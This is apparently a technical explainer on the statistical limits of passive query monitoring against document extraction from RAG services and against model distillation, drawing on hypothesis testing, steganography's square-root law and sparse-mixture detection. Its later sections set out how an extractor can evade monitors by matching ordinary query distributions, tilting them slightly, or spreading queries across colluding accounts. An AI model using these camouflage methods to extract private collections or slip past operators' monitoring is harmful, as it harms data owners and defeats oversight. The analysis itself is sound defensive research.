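# Limits of passive detection in adversarial retrieval: why monitoring queries struggles to separate extraction from ordinary use

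## Retrieval services, extraction and passive monitoring

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search step fetches from a document collection. Firms, hospitals and universities use RAG to let people query unpublished documents through a chat window. Users never see the files, but each answer reveals a little of the collection, and somebody who asks enough questions can reconstruct much of it. Extraction is the recovery of a large part of a private document collection through its query interface.

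An operator who wants to stop extraction without making the service worse for everyone else has one obvious resource, the record of users' queries. Whether that record can separate an extractor from a busy but honest user is a statistical question, and researchers can now answer much of it with proofs, experiments and traffic logs.

### The path of one query

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG with a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, processed each piece z in advance and stored the result d(z). When a question x arrives, a second encoder computes an embedding q(x) with the same number of entries. The retriever then scores each piece by the inner product d(z)·q(x), which is the sum of the products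 of matching entries. The training process rewards high scores between questions and passages that contain their answers, so a high score suggests that a piece is relevant. Other systems use cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two embeddings and ignores their magnitude. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists both measures as standard choices.

The retriever keeps the k best-scoring pieces, called the "top-k" (Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 in training). The service joins these pieces to the question, and the generator, a language model, writes an answer from the combined text.

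An operator can log data at each step. *RAGPulse* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a trace from a service that answers questions about university policy and has served more than 40,000 students and staff since April 2024. Each record holds the time of the request, its session, the identifiers of the retrieved passages, and the lengths of the full input and the answer. One sample request retrieved six passages and had a full input of 3,861 tokens (word fragments) and an answer of 127 tokens. The public trace covers 7,106 requests from a single week, with hashed identifiers in place of all text. The operators' own database also keeps a user identifier, which is important for spotting extraction. An operator could also store the question, its embedding, the similarity scores and the answer, since the service already handles all of them.

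For a single query, logging the retrieved passages and the answer adds no evidence about why the person asked beyond what the query already contains. The query and the collection determine the passages, and the query, the passages and any randomness in the generator determine the answer. Passage identifiers can only make the evidence in the query easier to use. Over a longer exchange, earlier answers do matter, because an extractor may choose the next question based on the last answer, and an operator who sees both can look for that dependence.

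### Three things an attacker may want

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) models extraction from a finite collection of items, D, as a series of rounds. In round t, the attacker sends a query, the retriever returns a set of items, and the generator turns them into an answer. The attacker wants the answers from all T rounds together to cover as much as possible of a target set, which may be the whole of D. The score for the retrieval half of an attack is the number of different target items retrieved divided by the total number of items retrieved, so fetching the same item twice lowers the score.

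Membership inference aims only to find out whether a particular document is in the collection. The term comes from attacks on trained models, where *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) defines it as trying to learn whether a given sample belonged to the training data. Because the attack targets a single document, it may not require many queries, so a monitor that looks for long series of queries may miss it.

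Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the original's answers to queries. When the copy is a smaller "student" language model, researchers usually call this distillation. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, but no review of that size yet covers document collections.

Much of the evidence on model extraction also applies to retrieval services because the operator's problem has the same form. In both cases, an outsider sends queries, collects the answers and tries to cover a space without using too many queries, while the operator compares those queries with everyone else's. A theorem about how well any test can distinguish two sources of queries does not depend on what is behind the interface, so it holds for both models and retrieval services.

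The analogy fails because an attacker learns different things from each query. A model's answer to one input is informative about nearby inputs. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained small student models on the answers that various campaigns would have collected. One student that already had the underlying skill gained 9.8 points on a school mathematics test from 100 prompts, and no more from 900, while a student that lacked the skill kept improving up to 10,000 prompts. In contrast, a retrieval service that returns k passages per query can reveal at most k × T of them in T queries. Copying a collection of 10,000 passages at k = 5 therefore takes at least 2,000 queries, and copying the Wikipedia index of Lewis and colleagues would take at least 4.2 million. An extractor can't retrieve every passage in fewer queries, though a well-informed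 guess may fill in an occasional missing one.

Documents also differ in popularity, often enormously. *RAGCache* (2024) finds that a few documents account for most retrievals in its test collections. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 60% of requests refer to the top 3% of documents. *Shared Disk KV Cache Management for Efficient Multi-Instance Inference in RAG-Powered LLMs* (2025) reports that, on three other question sets, half of all queries needed only the most-retrieved 22.9%, 3.1% and 31.4% of documents. These questions come from benchmarks, not a live service, but Wang and colleagues found the same skew in their university traffic.

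An extractor who wants a whole document collection can't get it by asking only what ordinary users ask, because the service will keep returning the popular passages and the rest will turn up slowly or never. To get the rest, the extractor has to ask about things that few others ask about. A model also has more and less valuable regions, but it has no fixed set of items to collect. Negative results from model extraction may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about detection in document collections, at least where the extractor insists on full coverage. An extractor content with the popular passages, which may well be the ones worth having, avoids this difficulty.

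### A telling query and a telling stream

Some extraction attempts can be recognised from a single query because it contains an instruction to reproduce the retrieved text word for word, which few people with a real question would write. Qi and colleagues test a defence in which a language model classifies each incoming query as malicious or not. They identify its weakness as the assumption "that malicious intent is observable from the query text alone". If an attacker asks ordinary-looking questions, the text contains nothing for the model to detect.

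A passive monitor can still look for patterns across the stream of queries. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for well-grounded insights. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. Anthropic acknowledges that such a prompt "may seem benign on its own" and says the pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. That case concerns a model, but the same problem can arise with a document collection, where a hundred sensible questions, each about a different policy, can together cover the whole rulebook.

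For decades, computer security has distinguished signature detection, which looks for patterns marked as bad in advance, from anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual as suspect. Signatures work when a single query reveals the attack, but detecting extraction across a stream of queries requires anomaly detection, so the operator has to learn from past traffic what is usual. An early application to model extraction, the monitor in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), estimates how much a user, or several users pooling their results, could have recovered from the queries answered so far. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that methods of this family catch large numbers of structured queries but may work less well against attackers who mimic ordinary ones.

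The second case, a stream of individually ordinary queries, is harder to detect and shows the limits of passive monitoring. Wang and colleagues found that, in any given period, a large proportion of requests in ordinary traffic drew on the same or very similar passages. If two accounts fetch the same documents in the same hour, that is therefore only weak evidence of extraction.

### Why the purpose stays hidden

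A researcher surveying everything a university has written about student discipline might ask about each offence, each faculty and each appeal route, in order, over two weeks. An extractor trying to copy that part of the collection could send the same questions in the same order. The two differ only in what they intend to do with the answers, which query logs don't record.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, reach a similar conclusion about monitoring answers instead of queries. They argue that raising an alarm when an answer is too similar to the retrieved passages cannot separate permitted use from a leak, because a good RAG answer is supposed to be close in meaning to its passages. In their words, "the distinction lies in intent rather than observable meaning". They also accept that any useful service discloses something,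 and aim to prevent systematic reconstruction.

Khilar tested a monitor for model extraction that looks for groups of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual, and found that it detected "coordinated topic shift, not extraction". Simulated groups of honest evaluators, working through a public mathematics test from three or ten accounts, triggered it in about four weeks out of five, as often as real distillation prompts did. Extraction can also resemble ordinary use. Some reported campaigns forward the requests of real customers, so every query the operator sees was written by an ordinary user.

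An operator can avoid judging intent by treating broad coverage itself as the harm, regardless of who is querying. This policy is coherent, and the 2017 monitor comes close to it, but it treats legitimate users conducting broad surveys the same way as users attempting extraction. A commercial operator may accept that, but a university library probably would not.

### Watching, intervening and counting errors

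Passive monitoring means judging who is an extractor from the queries a service receives, without altering what the service returns. An active change deliberately alters what the service retrieves or returns, to expose an extractor or reduce the extractor's gain. Hiding a secret token in the retrieved text, as Xie and colleagues do, is an active change even though its purpose is detection. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models, separating defences that modify a model's output from reactive ones that monitor query patterns and limit query rates. Passive monitoring is attractive because honest users notice nothing until it raises an alarm.

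Two probabilities describe any such monitor. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that the test flags ordinary traffic, and power is the probability that it flags an extractor that is present. An operator trades one off against the other by moving the threshold, which traces a curve from flagging nobody, where both are 0, to flagging every account, where both are 1. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that nobody can work out where the curve runs without a statistical model of normal traffic.

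A reviewer most wants to know the test's precision, the probability that a flagged account belongs to an extractor. Precision depends on how rare extractors are as well as on the test's power and false-alarm rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, of which 50 are extracting, a test with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 45 extractors and about 1,000 of the other 99,950 accounts. Of these roughly 1,045 flagged accounts, 45 would belong to extractors, a precision of about 4%. Khilar mentions the proportion used here, 0.05%, as what 50 colluding accounts would amount to on a production service, but the true share on any given service is unknown.

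| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.045% | about 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 45 | 82% |

More power hardly helps. A test that caught all 50 extractors at the same 1% false-alarm rate would still have a precision below 5%.

The argument comes from the journal version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which imagines a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, "by which time no one will care when the alarm goes off". That last claim is a judgement about people. Axelsson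 admits that nobody had tested it in computer security, and supports it with studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes the same case with users instead of records, which is closer to the position of a retrieval service's operator.

The workload from a 1% false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the rate counts. If it applies to each account each week, it means a thousand false alarms every week. Khilar's monitor tests a whole week's traffic at once and is designed to fire in at most 1% of the weeks without a campaign, which is about one false alarm in two years.

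Waiting for a second alarm is a natural way to try to raise the 4% precision, but it probably helps less than it would if an ordinary account's false alarms were independent from one week to the next. With independence, only about 10 of the 99,950 ordinary accounts would trip the test two weeks running, against about 40 of the 50 extractors, and precision would be 80%. Accounts that trip the test by chance will mostly not trip it the following week, but the researcher working through the disciplinary code will trip it again for the same reason.

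## How well any test can separate two query streams

A better test might avoid flagging that researcher and still catch the extractor, but only if their queries differ in a statistically detectable way. To find the limit of what any test could achieve, we can imagine an operator with advantages that no real operator has. This operator has a single account to judge, knows the exact query distributions of an ordinary user, P0, and of an extractor, P1, and only has to decide which of them produced the record. An extractor who can evade this operator can also evade one who must learn P0 from past traffic and guess at P1. The results below come from statistics and from research on hidden communication, and they apply to both document collections and models.

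### The best possible test

For a record of queries x, the likelihood ratio P1(x)/P0(x) is how many times more likely the record is under extraction than under ordinary use. The likelihood-ratio test flags the account if this ratio exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets so that the false-alarm rate is α. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has more power, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

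The proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma starts from the fact that flagging a record x adds P0(x) to the false-alarm probability and P1(x) to the power. If the false-alarm probability can be at most α, the operator gets the most power by flagging the records with the highest likelihood ratios, P1(x)/P0(x), first. Any other selection replaces some of these records with ones that add less power for the same increase in false alarms. The lemma holds for any number of queries, and *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) takes it as the standard answer to the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

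Suppose 5% of an ordinary user's queries concern documents the extractor wants, and 50% of the extractor's do. Suppose also that the two users' queries about those documents have the same distribution, as do their queries about everything else. If the operator sees a single query and it concerns the wanted documents, the likelihood ratio is 50/5 = 10. Otherwise it is 50/95, or about 0.53. Flagging every query about the wanted documents gives a power of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1% has to flag a random fifth of those queries, which cuts the power to 10%. By the lemma, no test on a single query has higher power at either false-alarm rate.

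A simpler ceiling follows from the total variation distance between P0 and P1, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. A test amounts to a set R of records that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P0(R) and its power is P1(R). The difference between these two numbers can't exceed the largest such difference over all sets, so

power ≤ α + TV(P0, P1).

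Tests that make some decisions at random are averages of tests that don't, so they obey the same limit. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses an equivalent form, in which the smallest possible value of α + β is 1 − TV, where β is the probability of missing an extractor. In the example, TV is 45%, and the test that flags every query about the wanted documents achieves the minimum, with α + β = 5% + 50% = 55%. At α = 1%, the upper limit on the detection rate is 46%, but the best test reaches only 10%, so the limit can be far above what an operator can achieve.

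The bound is exact in the case that matters most here, where an extractor's queries follow the same distribution as an ordinary user's (law matching). TV is then zero and power is at most α, so the operator would do as well by ignoring the queries and flagging 1% of accounts at random. On the service imagined earlier, with 50 extractors among 100,000 accounts, that would catch 0.5 extractors on average. More computing power, a better embedding or a better classifier wouldn't help, because anything the operator computes from the queries can contain no more evidence than the queries themselves.

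Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, set out the same reasoning for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object such as a photograph. A passive observer has to decide whether an object carries a message, and Cachin measures security by how far the distribution of objects with messages differs from that of innocent ones. The match has to cover everything the observer records. An extractor who copies the topics of ordinary queries but sends one every thirty seconds all night has not matched their timing.

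### Evidence from many queries

Exact matching is a special case. A more typical extractor differs a little from ordinary users on each query, and the operator hopes that these differences will add up. Total variation distance has no simple rule for combining queries, so relative entropy is easier to use here. Relative entropy, written D(P1‖P0) and measured in nats, is the average of ln(P1(x)/P0(x)) when P1 produces the queries. For n independent queries, it is exactly n times its value for one query.

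Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy back into total variation distance: TV ≤ √(D/2). Substituting n independent queries gives

power ≤ α + √(nD/2).

Suppose the extractor in the example puts 6% of queries into the wanted group instead of 50%. D falls to about 0.00099 nats per query. After 100 queries the square root is 0.22, so no test with a 1% false-alarm rate can have more than 23% power. After about 2,000 queries the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the test's power. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits how reliably any test can detect a short campaign, but it doesn't show how quickly a test could detect a longer one.

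The factor n depends on queries being independent, and real queries aren't, because people ask follow-up questions. The ceiling of α + TV still holds, since P0 and P1 can be distributions over entire records, including the order of the queries and any influence of earlier answers on later queries. But an operator can no longer get the distance between these distributions by studying queries one at a time.

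Suppose an ordinary user puts 5% of queries into the wanted group, as before, but in bursts, so that after one such query the next is also about the group half the time. An extractor also puts 5% of queries there but picks each one independently. Individual queries from the two have identical distributions, so a test based on any single query has no power beyond α. A test that uses pairs of neighbouring queries gains about 0.033 nats of evidence from each new query and would typically detect the extractor after about 140 queries.

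Sullivan, Madhow and colleagues (2006), in *Steganalysis for Markov Cover Data With Applications to Images*, found this effect in photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. They modelled an image as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before, and computed relative entropy from pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Spread-spectrum hiding, a common technique, had seemed safe in analyses that assumed independent pixels. The pairwise measure showed that it was at risk of detection, and a detector built on neighbouring pixels had error rates as low as 4%. Matching the frequency of each topic may be similarly weak protection for an extractor if the order of its queries differs from an ordinary user's.

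Dependence between queries can also hurt the operator. If one decision about what to work on generates ten queries, those ten may hold little more evidence than the decision itself. An operator who counts them as ten independent observations will overestimate the evidence and raise too many false alarms.

### How long detection takes

If the operator fixes α and waits for n independent queries, the best test's probability of missing the extractor shrinks roughly like exp(−n·D(P0‖P1)), by the Chernoff–Stein lemma. The order of the two distributions matters, because D(P0‖P1) is the average evidence of innocence in an ordinary user's query and D(P1‖P0) is the average evidence of extraction in an extractor's. In the example with shares of 5% and 50%, they are 0.49 and 0.83 nats. The two values converge as the extractor's behaviour approaches ordinary use.

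An operator can test after every query instead of waiting for a fixed number. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, does this by updating the likelihood ratio and raising an alarm as soon as it reaches a threshold, say 1/α. Any record that triggers the alarm is then at least 1/α times as likely under P1 as under P0. The probabilities under P1 of all the records on which the alarm first sounds add up to at most 1, so their probabilities under P0 add up to at most α. An ordinary user therefore has a probability of at most α of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

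On a logarithmic scale, the alarm sounds when the accumulated evidence reaches ln(1/α), which is 4.6 nats for α = 1%. Each of the extractor's queries adds D(P1‖P0) on average. The expected number of queries before detection is therefore about

ln(1/α) / D(P1‖P0).

Wald's formula for the expected number of queries ignores how far the last query overshoots the threshold. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer queries on average than Wald's sequential test. If an extractor puts 10% of queries into the wanted group and ordinary users put 5%, the formula gives about 223 queries, while a test whose length is fixed in advance needs about 600 to hold both kinds of error at 1%.

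Under the formula, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the detection time, because ln(1/α) rises from 4.6 to 9.2. Finding rare extractors is therefore difficult but not hopeless when D is known and positive. Waiting longer doesn't help if D is zero.

Khilar states this result for weekly scores instead of single queries and concludes that making a campaign look almost like ordinary traffic delays detection but doesn't prevent it. That holds if the campaign persists and the weekly scores are independent. An operator also can't compute the true likelihood ratio without knowing P1, so Khilar instead ranks each week's score among past weeks, which limits how much one week can contribute. With 320 past observation windows, a week's score can add at most about 2.24 nats, so at α = 1% even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to flag.

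At the other extreme, one query may be enough to detect extraction. If the extractor sends a query that no ordinary user would send, P0 is zero for that query, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the test flags it immediately. An instruction to print the retrieved text word for word comes close to this.

### The extraction law that is hardest to detect

An extractor who understands this will choose P1 to keep D small. Setting P1 = P0 would minimize D, but it would waste most queries on things the extractor doesn't want. Let S be the set of useful queries, meaning those that fetch the documents or teach the skill the extractor wants. Ordinary users put a share p of their queries in S, and the extractor requires a larger share c. The extractor therefore needs the distribution that puts a share c in S and is hardest to tell from P0.

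The relative entropy of any candidate Q splits into separate costs:

D(Q‖P0) = d(c|p) + c·D_inside + (1−c)·D_outside.

Here D_inside compares how the extractor and ordinary users choose among useful queries, D_outside does the same for the rest, and

d(c|p) = c ln(c/p) + (1−c) ln((1−c)/(1−p))

is the cost of having the wrong share in S. Relative entropy is never negative, so d(c|p) is the least that the extractor can pay. To pay no more than that, the extractor asks useful questions in exactly the proportions in which ordinary users ask them, and does the same with the others. The only remaining difference is the balance between the two groups.

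Khilar derives the same distribution more generally and calls it an exponential tilt, because it multiplies the weight of every useful query by the same factor and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. With p = 5% and c = 10%, useful queries become about 2.1 times as common relative to the rest. When queries depend on the ones before them, the tilt applies to the transitions between queries.

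The result means that a well-camouflaged extractor must ask the useful questions that ordinary users ask, at the same rates, as well as write them in a natural style. The ideal source is a large supply of real queries, which most outsiders don't have. For an operator who knows P0 perfectly and knows which account to watch, the minimum average time to detection is then ln(1/α)/d(c|p) queries. The table gives this minimum for p = 5% and α = 1%.

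| Extractor's useful share, c | Nats per query | Average queries to detection | Useful queries sent by then | Of those, beyond the ordinary share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.83 | about 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.021 | about 223 | 22 | 11 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | about 4,640 | 278 | 46 |

If 50% of an extractor's queries are useful for extraction, compared with 5% of an ordinary user's, each useful query multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10. Two at the start of the record therefore raise it to 100, which triggers the alarm. One ordinary user in 400 would also start with two useful queries by chance. If the extractor's share is only 6%, a useful query multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and any other query lowers it by about 1%, so the ratio rises and falls for thousands of queries before it climbs steadily.

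The last column shows that the extractor at 6% collects about four times as much surplus before detection as the one at 10%, but it sends about 21 times as many queries to do so.

### The square-root law

That exchange rate follows from the shape of d(c|p) near p. When c is close to p,

d(c|p) ≈ (c−p)² / (2p(1−p)).

The cost grows with the square of the excess, so halving the excess share makes each query a quarter as revealing. Over n queries, the evidence reaches the alarm level when n·d(c|p) = ln(1/α). The number of useful queries beyond the ordinary pn is m = n(c−p), and solving for it gives

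m ≈ √(2p(1−p)·n·ln(1/α)).

Sending a hundred times as many queries therefore allows only ten times the surplus of useful ones. Khilar applies this formula using a public log of ChatGPT conversations, in which 1.48% of ordinary queries were useful for the target task. At that rate, an extractor who sent 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in total, would get about 291 useful ones. The formula allows about 51 more. This example concerns model extraction, but the arithmetic would be the same for a group of documents.

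On average, the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold after those 51 queries, so an extractor can't safely send that many. By then, a fixed-length test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch the campaign nearly three times in four. An extractor who wants a low chance of being caught has to send considerably fewer, though the number would still grow with the square root of n.

Khilar credits the law to Ker's *A Capacity Result for Batch Steganography* (2007) and to Bash and colleagues. Ker had already argued, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, that the amount of data someone can safely hide across many objects grows only with the square root of the number of objects. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* applies the idea to a single image and reports experiments in which the detectability of three real hiding methods closely followed the law as image size changed.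 *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves a version for material in which each element depends on the previous one, provided that the changes that hide the message are independent of one another.

Bash and colleagues derived a square-root law for radio. Alice sends a message to Bob while Willie, a passive warden, listens through noise and tries to tell whether anyone is transmitting. A weak signal slightly raises the power Willie receives, and the relative entropy between signal and silence grows with the square of the signal's power. Over n uses of the channel the total relative entropy is n times as large, so to keep it constant Alice has to cut her power in proportion to 1/√n. The length of the message she can reliably send then grows only in proportion to √n. If she makes the length grow faster than that, then as n grows either Willie detects her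 almost surely or Bob can't decode the message reliably. The total amount she can send has no upper limit, but the amount per channel use falls towards zero.

An innocent Alice sends nothing, so everything she transmits is excess. Extraction is harder to detect because innocent users already ask useful questions, and an extractor can ask pn of them, the ordinary share, without becoming easier to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the square-root law for channels on which no mixture of active signals looks like silence. Where some mixture does, the sender can match the innocent distribution exactly and keep sending at a constant rate. An extractor who wants only what ordinary users want can do the same, so the yield grows in proportion to the number of queries, and the square-root law limits only what the extractor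 gets beyond the ordinary share.

The expected detection time of 4,640 queries also depends on the operator knowing the ordinary share, p, precisely. If the operator knows only that p lies between 4% and 6%, an extractor at c = 6% is consistent with ordinary use, and the expected detection time becomes infinite. Khilar says that, in general, the D in Wald's formula becomes the smallest relative entropy between the extractor's distribution and any ordinary distribution that the operator can't rule out. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) gives the corresponding rate for fixed-length tests against broad families of ordinary distributions, including when the other side changes its behaviour arbitrarily from one observation to the next.

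Radio research has found the same weakness. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites several proofs that Alice can send at a steady positive rate, rather than one that falls to zero, when Willie is unsure how strong the background noise is. The square-root law therefore assumes a very well-informed defender. A real operator has to estimate normal use from changing traffic, in which honest users also cluster on the same topics, so an extractor can probably take more.

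### What mimicry costs in coverage

An extractor whose queries imitate ordinary use keeps retrieving the same popular documents. To illustrate how large this effect can be, suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents and each query retrieves one. In ordinary use, 90% of retrievals are spread evenly over 1,000 popular documents, and the other 10% evenly over the remaining 9,000.

After 10,000 retrievals that follow the ordinary pattern, each popular document has turned up nine times on average, and the extractor almost certainly has all 1,000. The other 9,000 documents account for about 1,000 retrievals, including some repeats, which yield about 946 different documents. The extractor therefore has about 1,950 documents, or 19% of the collection. With the same number of retrievals, an extractor who samples all documents uniformly gets each one with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Reaching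 63% of the collection with the ordinary pattern takes about 80,000 retrievals.

Uniform sampling is also easy to detect. It sends 90% of queries to unpopular documents, compared with 10% for ordinary users, so each query for an unpopular document multiplies the likelihood ratio by nine. At α = 1%, the ideal operator would detect it after about four queries. Against an operator this well informed, the extractor would gain little by requesting unpopular documents only slightly more often than ordinary users do. Over 10,000 retrievals, the square-root law allows about 91 extra requests for them, which raises coverage from about 19.5% under complete mimicry to about 20.3%.

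Never requesting the same unpopular document twice would also expose an extractor if ordinary requests were independent draws, as the invented model assumes. Under that assumption, 288 requests for unpopular documents would contain no repeats in only about one record in a hundred, and an extractor behaving normally otherwise would make that many such requests after some 2,900 retrievals. This result depends heavily on the model, because a real person who has just read an obscure document may have no reason to request it again, and an absence of repeats would then be ordinary.

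How much the loss of coverage matters depends on what the extractor wants. For someone who needs the whole collection, the loss is roughly eightfold in this example, and it would be smaller for a less skewed collection. Someone who wants only the documents that people use can get practically all of them with a query distribution that no test can distinguish from the ordinary one. For models, Khilar instead measured how much capability a student loses when its training prompts have to look natural.

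Even an extractor that perfectly mimicked ordinary use would need many queries, and an account that sent 10,000 of them would stand out by volume alone. The extractor can avoid this by spreading the queries across many accounts. The operator then has to work out which accounts' queries belong together before combining the evidence.

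## Unknown accounts, ordinary group behaviour and drifting records

The ideal operator in the previous section read every query in full, knew which account to judge and knew exactly how ordinary users behave. A real operator works from embeddings or other summaries, watches thousands of accounts at once, and learns what is ordinary from past traffic that may already include an extractor's queries. Each of these limitations lowers the power a test can reach, whether the service gives access to a document collection or a model, and more data makes up for only some of the loss.

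### Features instead of queries

A monitor rarely tests raw text. It first converts each query into a feature, such as an embedding or a topic label, using some fixed function f. The data-processing inequality limits how much evidence survives the conversion:

D(f(P1)‖f(P0)) ≤ D(P1‖P0).

Here f(P1) is the distribution of the features when P1 produces the queries. The same rule holds for total variation distance, because any set of features that triggers an alarm corresponds to a set of queries. Every test on the features is therefore also a test on the queries, so the earlier ceiling of α + TV applies to it.

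Suppose, as before, that 5% of ordinary queries concern the documents an extractor wants, and that the monitor receives only a topic label, which is wrong for one query in ten. The label then marks 14% of ordinary queries as being about the wanted documents. For an extractor with a 50% share of useful queries, the evidence per query falls from 0.83 to 0.37 nats, and the average time to detection at α = 1% rises from about 6 queries to about 13. For an extractor with a 6% share, it rises from about 4,640 queries to about 17,600. The same labelling error therefore increases detection time proportionally more when the extractor is subtle.

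More queries can make up for this loss unless f gives both kinds of user the same distribution of features. A monitor that records only topics will never detect an extractor with an ordinary mix of topics, however odd the wording. Richer features help. In one of Khilar's experiments, keeping 384 numbers from each embedding instead of 32 raised the detection of a broad campaign from 18% to 35%. But an operator also has to learn the features' ordinary distribution, which is harder with more features.

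Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a more specific bound for monitors that look for suspiciously similar queries. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier typically sends many near-copies of one picture and watches how the answers change. Several defences therefore store recent queries and raise an alarm when a new one falls within a distance τ of a stored one.

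Let M be the average distance between two ordinary queries, and suppose the conversion to features stretches every distance by a factor between K_L and K_U. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction M/t of ordinary pairs lie farther apart than t. A large τ would therefore match too many ordinary pairs, and a false-alarm rate of α limits it to K_U·M/(1−α). An attack query that differs from its original by δ can trigger the alarm only if K_L‖δ‖ is at most τ. Together these give

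detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L)·M/(1−α)).

The bound falls as the attacker spreads queries more widely relative to ordinary ones, but it is loose. The false-alarm rate α enters only through 1/(1−α), which is 1.01 at α = 1% and 1.0001 at α = 0.01%, so the bound barely changes between rates whose difference matters a great deal to an operator. Here α is the chance that one pair of ordinary queries matches, so a monitor with a million stored queries would need an α of about one in 100 million to keep the chance of any false match near 1%.

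In experiments with two image defences, Hooda and colleagues found that wider variations were harder to detect without more false alarms, but also gave the attacker a worse estimate of how to alter the image. Someone extracting documents probably doesn't face this trade-off. Near-copies of a query mostly fetch passages the extractor already has, so varied queries cover more of the collection, while ordinary users keep returning to popular documents. A monitor that treats similarity as suspicious could therefore flag ordinary users more often than the extractor.

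### A few colluders among many accounts

Defences that keep a record for each account assume that the operator can tie queries to identifiable users and that those users collaborate little or not at all. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) states this assumption explicitly, also in the context of adversarial examples. Extractors can break it by opening more accounts. Hooda and colleagues mention a similarity-based defence against model theft that forced the attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy a single model, which makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

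Suppose that, among 100,000 accounts sending 20 queries each, 50 appear unrelated but are colluding in one campaign. The colluders send 10% of their queries to the wanted group, compared with 5% for everyone else. An operator who knew which 50 accounts were colluding could pool their 1,000 queries to get about 21 nats of evidence, more than four times what an alarm at α = 1% requires.

Without that knowledge, pooling all the traffic is useless. The campaign adds about 50 useful queries to a total of 100,000, which varies by about 300 by chance. Testing the accounts one at a time is not much better. A rule that flagged anyone with five or more useful queries would catch about two colluders and some 260 ordinary users.

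Statisticians know this problem as the detection of a sparse mixture. In the version that Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse, each of A accounts would receive a score. Ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If there is a campaign, a small share ε of the scores have mean μ instead. Write ε = A^(−s) and μ = √(2r ln A), so that s measures how rare the colluders are and r how much each one stands out. As A grows, the likelihood-ratio test separates the two cases almost perfectly if r is above

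- s − 1/2, for s between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1−s))², for s between 3/4 and 1.

Below this detection boundary, which Yuri Ingster had found earlier, every test fails.

With 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts, s is about 0.66 and the boundary is at μ ≈ 1.9. If an account's score is its surplus of useful queries divided by the standard deviation, μ grows with the square root of the number of queries the account sends and reaches 1.9 after about 70 queries. Identifying the colluders takes a stronger signal than detecting that they exist. At μ ≈ 3.9, half of the colluders score above a level that only about five ordinary accounts reach.

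| The operator's position | Queries per colluder | Queries in the whole campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows which 50 accounts to pool | about 4 | about 223 |
| Needs to detect that a campaign exists | about 70 | about 3,500 |
| Needs to name half of the accounts | about 290 | about 14,400 |

These figures are rough, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of accounts grows without limit. They also assume that the operator knows which documents the extractor wants.

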